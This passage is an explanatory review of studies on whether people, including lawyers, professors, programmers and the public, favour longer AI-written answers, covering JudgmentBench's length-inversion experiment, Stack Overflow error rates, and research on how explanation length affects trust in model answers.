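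Length can't explain the whole ranking, because raters ranked the same four texts differently when the question changed. The longest top comments ranked first when raters chose the best reply overall, but below both versions of GPT-4o's advice when raters thought about the months ahead. With only 49 raters, some of that change could be due to chance. If the change is real, imagining following the advice may make people less impressed by a long reply. Kumar and colleagues could check this by adding word counts for all four versions to their analysis.

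## Lawyers judging legal work when the shorter answer is made longer

Halving the length of ChatGPT's answers reduced its lead over the advice columnists by about a fifth. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues instead made the shorter of two answers the longer one, and found a much bigger effect. At first, lawyers chose the better of two pieces of legal work 70.3% of the time. When the weaker piece was the longer one, they chose the better piece only 43.7% of the time. An AI model wrote both pieces, so the study doesn't compare AI with experts, but the raters were experts and the researchers set the lengths.

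### Thirty legal tasks at three levels of quality

The study was designed mainly to test whether lawyers judge quality better by comparing two pieces of work or by scoring each against a checklist. Its 30 tasks came from a collection that the legal AI company Harvey built to resemble work at large law firms, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favour or drafting questions for prospective jurors.

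Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. The researchers gave it the same instructions each time, except for a profile of six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. They set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", and had the model write 50 answers to each task at each level. The prompt told the model to be concise and not to use a paragraph where one sentence would do. It still wrote more at the higher levels, because depth and completeness both take space. In the median task, the excellent answers were 1.38 times as long as the good ones and 1.99 times as long as the intermediate ones.

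The researchers deliberately kept the differences in quality subtle. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent piece to the good one in 69 of 100 test pairs. Other ways of varying quality produced agreement of up to 90%, but the researchers rejected them because they made the comparisons too easy.

Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then made 1,530 comparisons, with no ties allowed. They knew that AI had written everything, so guesses about the author couldn't affect their choices.

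Most of the lawyers must have skimmed, because the median comparison took them just under two minutes. The published ratios and gaps suggest typical lengths of about 1,000, 1,400 and 2,000 words for the three levels. A lawyer comparing all three versions of a task would have had about 4,400 words to read and typically spent about six minutes on them. That is more than 700 words a minute, roughly three times a normal reading speed, even if they opened none of the reference documents.

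### How often the longer piece won

The better piece was longer in 99.3% of pairs, but the lawyers chose the better piece in only 66.9%, so they chose the shorter one about a third of the time.

A larger gap in length did not clearly raise that share:

| Difference in length | Better piece chosen |
|---|---|
| 3–337 words | 64.0% |
| 337–595 words | 67.1% |
| 596–961 words | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 words | 65.7% |

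Yang and colleagues found no trend (p = 0.206). They suggest that the lawyers may have responded more to which piece was longer than to how much longer it was. Alternatively, the number of extra words may be the wrong measure. Four hundred extra words double the length of a short email but are barely noticeable in a long memo. If the biggest gaps came mostly from the longest documents, they may not have looked especially big to the lawyers. Chatbot Arena avoids this problem by dividing the difference in length by the total length of both answers.

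Yang and colleagues also suggest that the lawyers may have been fast partly because they took shortcuts, such as favouring the longer piece. If length were mainly a shortcut for people in a hurry, one would expect the lawyers to choose the longer piece more often in their faster evaluations. But they chose the better piece, which was nearly always the longer one, in about 65% of their faster evaluations and about 71% of their slower ones.

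Experience made a larger difference. Lawyers with up to seven years of practice chose the better piece about 74% of the time, but those with at least 20 years did so only 56% of the time. Perhaps senior lawyers are less impressed by length, or perhaps they didn't think the "excellent" pieces were much better. The most senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could also come from a few people's tastes.

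### Making the weaker piece longer

For the length inversion, the researchers left each excellent piece unchanged and lengthened the weaker one to reverse the gap between them. If the excellent piece had 2,000 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the target for the new version of the weaker piece was 3,000.

The model wrote the new version from scratch, with the same quality settings as before and an added instruction giving a word count. The researchers accepted the first complete version that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent piece. When a version didn't qualify, they changed the requested word count. For example, if they requested 3,000 words and got 2,500, they would next request 3,600.

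Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, now with the longer version of the weaker piece. They chose the excellent piece 131 times, down from 211 the first time.

Half of the drop in the win rate is L, the part of the original advantage that goes with length. Q, the rest of the advantage, is the average of the two win rates minus 50%:

L = (0.703 − 0.437) / 2 = 0.133

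Q = (0.703 + 0.437) / 2 − 0.5 = 0.070

At equal length, L disappears, so the excellent piece would win 57.0% of the time. Length accounts for 13.3 of the piece's original 20.3 percentage points above chance, or about 66%.

| | Excellent against intermediate | Excellent against good | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Excellent piece chosen before | 74.4% | 64.2% | 70.3% |
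| Excellent piece chosen after | 42.8% | 45.0% | 43.7% |
| L (goes with length) | 15.8 points | 9.6 points | 13.3 points |
| Q (everything else) | 8.6 points | 4.6 points | 7.0 points |
| Implied win rate at equal length | 58.6% | 54.6% | 57.0% |

These estimates are imprecise because they depend on only 12 lawyers. The 95% confidence interval for L runs from 5.7 to 20.5 points, and the one for Q from 0.7 to 13.2 points. Length could therefore account for between about 44% and 94% of the original advantage. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they don't allow for similarities between judgments of the same task.

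### Why L isn't a pure measure of bias

Yang and colleagues warn that L is not the same as length bias, because the longer drafts may contain more useful analysis. The instruction to write more could also have changed the drafts in other ways. For example, if the model padded them with repetition, the lawyers may have liked them less than naturally long drafts, and L would be too low.

A useful check would have been to give the model the same kind of word-count instruction, but with the original length as the target. If the lawyers had still chosen the excellent piece about 70% of the time, the instruction itself would probably not have caused the drop. Reber and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by comparing rewritten texts only with other rewritten texts.

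The calculation also assumes that being longer helped the excellent piece as much as being shorter later hurt it. This is reasonable if the lawyers noticed only which piece was longer or responded to the number of extra words, but less reasonable if they responded to relative length. In the example above, the excellent piece is at first twice as long as its rival, but the new rival is only one and a half times as long as the excellent piece. On Arena's measure, a gap of 0.33 in favour of the excellent piece becomes a gap of 0.20 against it. Dividing the 31.7-point drop for these pairs in the same proportion attributes 19.8 points to the excellent piece's original length advantage, instead of 15.8. It would then win only 54.6% of the time at equal length, instead of 58.6%.

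Length's share here, two thirds, is much larger than the fifth in the advice column study, even though ChatGPT's answers there were also about twice as long as the columnists'. One reason is that Yang and colleagues made the differences in quality small, so little was left once length was removed. If those differences had been more obvious, Q would have been larger and length's share smaller, even if lawyers cared just as much about length.

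But the effect also seems larger in percentage points. ChatGPT lost about six points against the columnists when lengths were equal, while the excellent pieces would lose about 16 against the intermediate ones. Length may have stood out more to the lawyers because they were skimming two documents by the same model, with the same layout and much the same tone. People comparing a columnist's joke with GPT-4's sympathy had a lot to react to besides length. Sampling error could also explain part of the difference.

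### Whether the longer pieces covered more

The checklists in the same study provide some evidence about whether the extra words were useful. For about half of the tasks they completed, the lawyers scored each piece against a checklist that legal experts had written for that task, instead of comparing pieces. The checklists covered structure and style as well as substance, with deductions for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material.

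On these lists, the longer and supposedly better pieces had hardly any advantage. The better piece got the higher total score in only 54.2% of pairs, counting ties as half. Excellent pieces were typically twice as long as intermediate ones, but on an individual item they earned the same number of points 75.4% of the time, more 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time.

GPT-5.4 scored the pieces against the same lists. It awarded an average of 9.4 points to intermediate pieces and only 10.3 to excellent ones, and it deducted more from the excellent pieces, an average of 3.0 points against 1.9. After deductions, the excellent pieces scored slightly lower, at 7.3 points against 7.5.

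Most of the extra text therefore seems to have added few of the points on the experts' lists. This makes it more plausible that part of L is length bias. However, the lists may have missed what made the longer pieces better. Yang and colleagues mention persuasiveness and strategic judgement as qualities that lawyers recognize but find hard to list. The lawyers' scores were also noisy, with only moderate agreement when several scored the same piece, and this noise would hide some of the difference between the levels.

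### Law professors at similar length

Salinas et al. (2026) compared AI with human lawyers and took length into account. Julian Nyarko of Stanford worked on both this study and *JudgmentBench*. The researchers asked law professors to write questions that students might ask in a contracts course. The professors wrote short answers to some of them, and language models answered them too. The professors then read pairs of unlabelled answers and chose the one they would rather give a student.

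According to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Salinas et al.: Law Professors Prefer AI over Peer Answers*, 16 professors judged 2,918 comparisons on 40 questions, and the AI answers had an average win rate of 75.3%. Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat* reports that the researchers calibrated the AI answers to match the human ones in length and structure. The professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues'.

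If the answers were closely matched in length, this is one of the strongest results for AI in these comparisons. The AI's result was 25 points above chance, slightly more than ChatGPT's 23 points against the columnists at equal length, and the judges here were specialists in the subject. It would also mean that lawyers can strongly prefer an AI's answers even when they aren't longer.

The best professor did about as well as the AI systems, so much of the AI's lead in average win rate must come from the other professors' weaker results. The study also removed one of a teacher's natural advantages by requiring both sides to avoid references to particular lectures or slides. A professor answering her own student could normally point to a case they had discussed the week before.

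### When the lawyers wrote more

AI legal advice has done better than lawyers' advice with members of the public, even when the AI's answers were shorter. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) used 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, based on real ones from a Reddit forum. Three lawyers and ChatGPT (GPT-4o) each wrote a short paragraph of advice. The lawyers didn't know what the study was about and hadn't seen ChatGPT's answers.

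Each participant read nine answers from ChatGPT and nine from the lawyers, one per question. They rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, on a scale from 1 to 9:

| | ChatGPT | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 124 words | 170 words |
| Range of lengths | 93–176 words | 107–276 words |
| Reading difficulty (higher is harder) | 72 | 57 |
| Confidence, author hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
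| Confidence, author hidden (78 new people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Confidence, author shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |

The lawyers' answers were 37% longer than ChatGPT's, even after the researchers cut introductions that repeated the facts of the case, mostly from the property lawyer's answers. A preference for longer answers would have helped the lawyers, so it can't explain ChatGPT's lead when the author was hidden.

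ChatGPT's lead was small, though, at half a point in the first experiment and a quarter of a point in the second. Participants never saw two answers to the same question side by side, so they may hardly have noticed the difference in length. The result shows that AI can come out ahead without writing more, but it gives little evidence of how strongly people favour longer answers when they can compare them directly.

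ChatGPT's answers were harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken difficult language for good advice. They also think lawyers tend to hedge while chatbots sound too sure of themselves, although they didn't count hedges in the answers. If either explanation is right, ChatGPT's style helped it, much as length may have helped it elsewhere.

The study didn't check whether the advice was correct, and ChatGPT's confident answers could be misleading. One question came from someone whose council had rejected a planned metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height rules doesn't need planning permission, and that the rules don't restrict its colour or material unless the property is listed or in a protected area. A person who acted on ChatGPT's answer might give up a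 fence they were entitled to build.

The researchers considered giving both sides the same word limit but decided this would make the advice less realistic. Howe and colleagues gave a similar reason for setting no limit in their first survey. Here the lack of a limit helps to interpret the result, because the lawyers wrote more.

### Professional work in other fields

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison from OpenAI, also includes legal work among its 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks based on their own work, along with the finished product. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the professional's version with an AI's, without being told which was which. The work included reports, spreadsheets and slides. An average task took the professionals about seven hours, and an average comparison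 took the graders over an hour.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons on 220 of the tasks, so the graders preferred the professional's version slightly more than half the time. GPT-5 won 39.0% outright and GPT-4o won 12.5%. The models did best on tasks that took a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Similarly, in the medical studies, AI did worse against doctors who had put more work into their answers. OpenAI's models had been improving quickly on this test, so newer ones would probably do better.

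Patwardhan and colleagues don't report the length of the AI and expert work or adjust for it. A word count would mean little for a spreadsheet or slides, but they could easily have included one for written reports.

The most common reason graders gave for GPT-5's losses was poor formatting, while Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and appearance. Win rates also varied widely by file type. In The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude's win rate is 46% for PDFs and 48% for PowerPoint files, but only 14% for plain text. GPT-5's win rate for plain text is 22%.

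The medical and advice studies in which AI often won also used plain text, so AI writing doesn't automatically appeal to experts. But the plain-text tasks in *GDPval* tended to come from different occupations and may have been harder for the models.

The blinding was imperfect here as well, because Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but didn't change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

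In another experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5 a long prompt about presentation. They instructed it to convert its files to images and check them for mistakes, to avoid unnecessary words, and to keep the message that came with the files to four sentences at most. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. Most of that gain probably came from fixing obvious faults, such as the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. Asking for fewer words evidently didn't cancel the gain, but the prompt changed too many things at once to show whether brevity helped.

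## Whether longer answers hide errors

When a lawyer prefers the longer of two memos, it's hard to tell whether the lawyer is wrong without an answer key. Most of the comparisons so far have this problem. Programming, trivia and exam questions are easier to check, because code can be tested and trivia questions have known answers. Researchers can use them to find out whether people who like or trust a longer answer are making a mistake.

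### ChatGPT's answers on Stack Overflow

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) took 517 questions from a March 2023 copy of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They gave the questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and checked its answers sentence by sentence against the accepted human answers, official documentation and tutorials.

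"Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?" found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and classed 77% as verbose, meaning that they were repetitive, off topic or unnecessarily detailed. One wrong sentence made the whole answer count as wrong, so a longer answer had more chances to fail. The researchers treated the human answers as a standard and didn't check them for errors in the same way, so the study has no human error rate to compare with the 52%.

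ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens and the human answers 214, a much smaller gap than in the Reddit medical study. But the standard deviation of the human lengths was 246 tokens, more than their average. A minority of very long answers must have pulled that average up, so the typical human answer was probably much shorter than 214 tokens.

Since 52% of the answers were wrong and 77% were verbose, at least 29% must have been both. For example, when a programmer asked about the differences between public, private and protected access in Java, ChatGPT gave long definitions of encapsulation, inheritance and other concepts without explaining the differences.

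Verbose answers weren't more common where errors were, though:

| Questions | Answers with an error | Verbose answers |
|---|---|---|
| Most viewed | 45% | 84% |
| Least viewed | 58% | 72% |
| Posted before ChatGPT's release | 47% | 83% |
| Posted after ChatGPT's release | 58% | 71% |
| Debugging | 55% | 60% |
| How to do something | 53% | 87% |
| Concepts | 52% | 84% |

ChatGPT was wordier and more accurate on popular and older questions. Kabir and colleagues suggest that its training data included more about these topics, so it could write more and get more right. Within each group of questions, verbose answers could still have been wrong more often than concise ones. The researchers noticed more irrelevant material in answers where ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. But a reader couldn't safely judge an answer's accuracy by its length.

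The researchers also counted types of words in another 2,000 pairs of answers. ChatGPT's answers used tentative words such as "perhaps" about 10% less often than the human answers did, and the human answers warned more often about side effects. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether chatbots hedge more than people, and it suggests they don't, at least about programming.

### What programmers preferred and what they missed

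Kabir and colleagues then asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human answers to up to eight questions. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight incorrectly. The programmers had 20 minutes and could run the code and search the web, but they could not use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT.

Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 34.82% of the time and the human answer 65.18% of the time. They failed to recognize incorrect answers 39.34% of the time. On scales from 1 to 5, they rated the human answers higher for correctness (4.41 against 3.21), concision (4.16 against 3.69) and usefulness (4.21 against 3.42). The ratings were about equal only for comprehensiveness, at 3.89 for the human answers and 3.98 for ChatGPT's.

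ChatGPT clearly lost, with a win rate of 35%, even though its answers were longer on average. The doctors in Hannover found many factual errors in ChatGPT's longer answers and rejected almost all of those answers. People who can spot the errors evidently don't choose answers by length.

Of the ChatGPT answers that the programmers preferred, 77.27% were wrong. This is worrying, but less so than it sounds, because most of ChatGPT's answers in this test were wrong. If the programmers had rated all eight questions equally often and picked ChatGPT's answers at random, 62.5% of their picks would have been wrong. The actual share still implies that they chose ChatGPT's answer about 43% of the time when it was wrong and 21% of the time when it was right.

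Being wrong probably doesn't make an answer more attractive. With 12 people and eight questions, one or two persuasive wrong answers could produce the whole difference. The study has only 56 pairs of ratings, and some published percentages don't correspond to a whole number of pairs (34.82% of 56 is 19.5), so it's unclear exactly what the researchers counted.

It also isn't clear that length hid the errors. In interviews, seven of the 12 programmers said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and its comprehensive, readable solutions had made them believe wrong answers. Comprehensive answers tend to be long, but the programmers also mentioned a lack of expertise and ChatGPT's humanlike writing. The researchers didn't test the effect of length, since they never gave anyone a shorter version of the same wrong answer.

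The error rate is also out of date. Kabir and colleagues tried GPT-4 on 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered six correctly. If GPT-4 also correctly answered every question that GPT-3.5 had got right, its overall error rate would have been about 37%. Models have improved at programming since then, so neither rate applies to current chatbots.

### The same answer with a longer explanation

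In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues ran the missing test on other kinds of questions. They had language models answer multiple-choice exam questions or short trivia questions, then explain their answers. Participants read a question and the explanation, and estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct.

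In the experiment on length, 179 participants judged 40 questions each. The researchers had the models write long explanations, with no instruction about length, and short ones, with an instruction to use as few words as possible. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. These are the median lengths in words:

| Model and questions | Long explanation | Short explanation | No explanation |
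|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM 2 (Google), multiple choice | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 95 | 24 | 9 |

Each length came in three versions, worded to express that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Different participants saw different versions of the same answer, and nobody saw the same question twice.

Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones (Bayes factor 25), and more confident with short explanations than with none (Bayes factor over 100). A Bayes factor of 25 means that the data are 25 times as likely if there is a difference as if there isn't. This is strong evidence of a difference, but it doesn't measure how large the difference is.

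Participants were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw long explanations. The researchers measured this with the AUC, which here is the probability that a participant gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect judgement gives 1. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. The Bayes factor for this comparison was 0.23, which is moderate evidence of no real difference.

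Both scores are so low partly because the models were instructed to sound sure or unsure, whether or not they were right. In another experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations and scored 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, which participants never saw, had higher AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. In a press release from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers describes a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

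Brief, accurate statements of uncertainty narrowed this gap. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the ratings in which the stated confidence matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, participants were better calibrated (their confidence was closer to the model's actual accuracy) and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones than participants who had read the ordinary explanations. An accurate "I am not sure" therefore seems to help readers more than another 80 words of explanation.

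### Why this is a cleaner test than a vote

A longer answer may deserve to win a preference vote because it contains better advice. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, however, the answer stays the same and only the explanation changes. If the AI answers A to a physics question, a longer explanation can't make A more likely to be correct.

The AUCs show that the extra confidence did not go mainly to the right answers, so it can't be justified that way. It also seems unlikely to have corrected excessive doubt about the multiple-choice questions, since readers of ordinary explanations already overestimated the models. The models got only 50% to 55% of these questions right, partly because the researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about.

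A language model can explain a wrong answer at length as easily as a right one, unlike a student writing a timed essay. Readers who treat length as evidence that a model's answer is correct are making an error, which researchers can measure without relying on anyone's taste.

The test didn't fully isolate the effect of length, because the longer explanations also contained different reasons. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together, and the correct answer was that they have the same velocity. When GPT-3.5 had to sound unsure in a few words, it gave only a reason for doubt. The long version began with doubts about direction but ended by agreeing that the carts would "indeed have the same velocity". Readers had good reason to be more confident after the long version, mainly because of that agreement rather than its length. A better test would pad an explanation without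 adding any new argument, as Hu and colleagues did for GPT-4 when they pasted an answer three times in a row.

Most participants also knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39%. An expert who could check the answer independently might ignore the length of the explanation.

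### Trust in medical advice of similar length

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, tested whether the public can recognize poor medical advice. An earlier version, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), details the experiments. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer them. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate. The researchers then picked 30 answers by doctors, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 less accurate ones.

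In the main blinded experiment, 96 members of the public each rated ten answers:

| | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 46.9 words | 43.6 words | 40.0 words |
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
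| Easy to understand (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

The researchers ran GPT-3 on its default settings, so they didn't control the length of its answers. They counted the words afterwards and found no significant difference between the AI's answers and the doctors', though the doctors wrote slightly more. Length therefore can't explain why people trusted the AI's poor answers about as much as the doctors' answers.

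The AI answers were easier to understand, which is a more likely explanation. Some of the doctors' replies are barely edited, and one begins "2 difficulties with: this question". However, the two groups' scores on a standard readability formula did not differ significantly.

Similar length may also have helped the blinding. In a separate experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right 50% to 53% of the time. The programmers in the Stack Overflow study identified ChatGPT's answers about 81% of the time, and seven of the 12 mentioned length as a clue.

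The accurate AI answers had an unfair advantage, since physicians had selected them for accuracy and nobody had screened the doctors' answers. A fairer comparison mixes the two AI groups in the proportions of the original 150 answers, 56% high accuracy and 44% low. The average for trust is then

0.56 × 4.26 + 0.44 × 4.06 = 4.17

which is still higher than the doctors' 3.85, with no help from length.

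The word "overtrust" in the title may be too strong, because some of the low-accuracy answers may have been better than their label. An answer could be labeled low-accuracy if three of the four physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy.

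In one of the paper's examples, the shorter answer was worse. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The AI answered in 16 words that it might, but that this wasn't guaranteed. The doctor's 66-word answer began with "No" and gave the explanation the patient needed: the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube.

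### Newer studies of explanations

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 looked at when explanations mislead people. They compared different kinds of explanation instead of different lengths of the same one, so they didn't repeat the length experiment with newer models.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer first and then saw the AI's suggestion. When the two differed, participants switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They could therefore tell right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent.

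*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check an AI's answers. People who got both the source document and an explanation written by a language model relied on the AI more, and trusted it more, than people who got only the document. A source document is usually much longer than an explanation of it, so the amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference. When an answer combined several pieces of information, people may have accepted it partly to avoid the effort of checking.

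Short explanations can mislead too. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who thought they might be able to solve a problem with more time were most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short explanation of how the model had reached it. People who couldn't solve the problem did better with explanations than with the solution alone. An explanation that listed points for and against the answer reduced false trust, although it was presumably longer than a one-sided summary of the same detail.

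Detail may still persuade people when an answer is wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper, describes a neuroradiology study in which people took GPT-4's detailed, fluent explanations as a sign of competence and deferred to it even when it was wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people given supporting evidence were overconfident when they misjudged a claim, with an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they were less confident with an AI's explanation than with evidence retrieved by a search.

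### When preferring the longer answer is a mistake

The harm from preferring longer answers depends on how often the answers are wrong. Suppose longer explanations lead people to accept ten more answers out of every hundred and, as the AUCs suggest, are equally persuasive for right and wrong answers. With the 52% error rate from Stack Overflow, about five of those ten answers would contain an error. With a model that is wrong 5% of the time, an average of one in 20 of the extra answers would contain an error, and most people would gain from being less suspicious. In medicine, accepting the extra answers could still do more harm than good, because the damage from one wrong answer can outweigh the benefit of nine right ones.

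Preferring a longer answer is reasonable if the extra words are correct and the reader needs them, as when they explain how long to rinse an eye or why an operation won't help. It's a mistake if the extra words are wrong, like much of the code in the Stack Overflow study, or add nothing, like a second reminder to see a doctor. Someone who needs to ask the question often can't tell the difference, and a preference vote doesn't show whether the choice was reasonable or mistaken.

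Kabir and colleagues labelled redundant, irrelevant and wrong material sentence by sentence, so their public data would allow a better test. Researchers could delete only the redundant sentences from ChatGPT's answers and show programmers either the full or the shortened version. Both versions would contain the same solution and the same mistakes, so if programmers missed more errors in the full version, the redundant sentences would be the cause.
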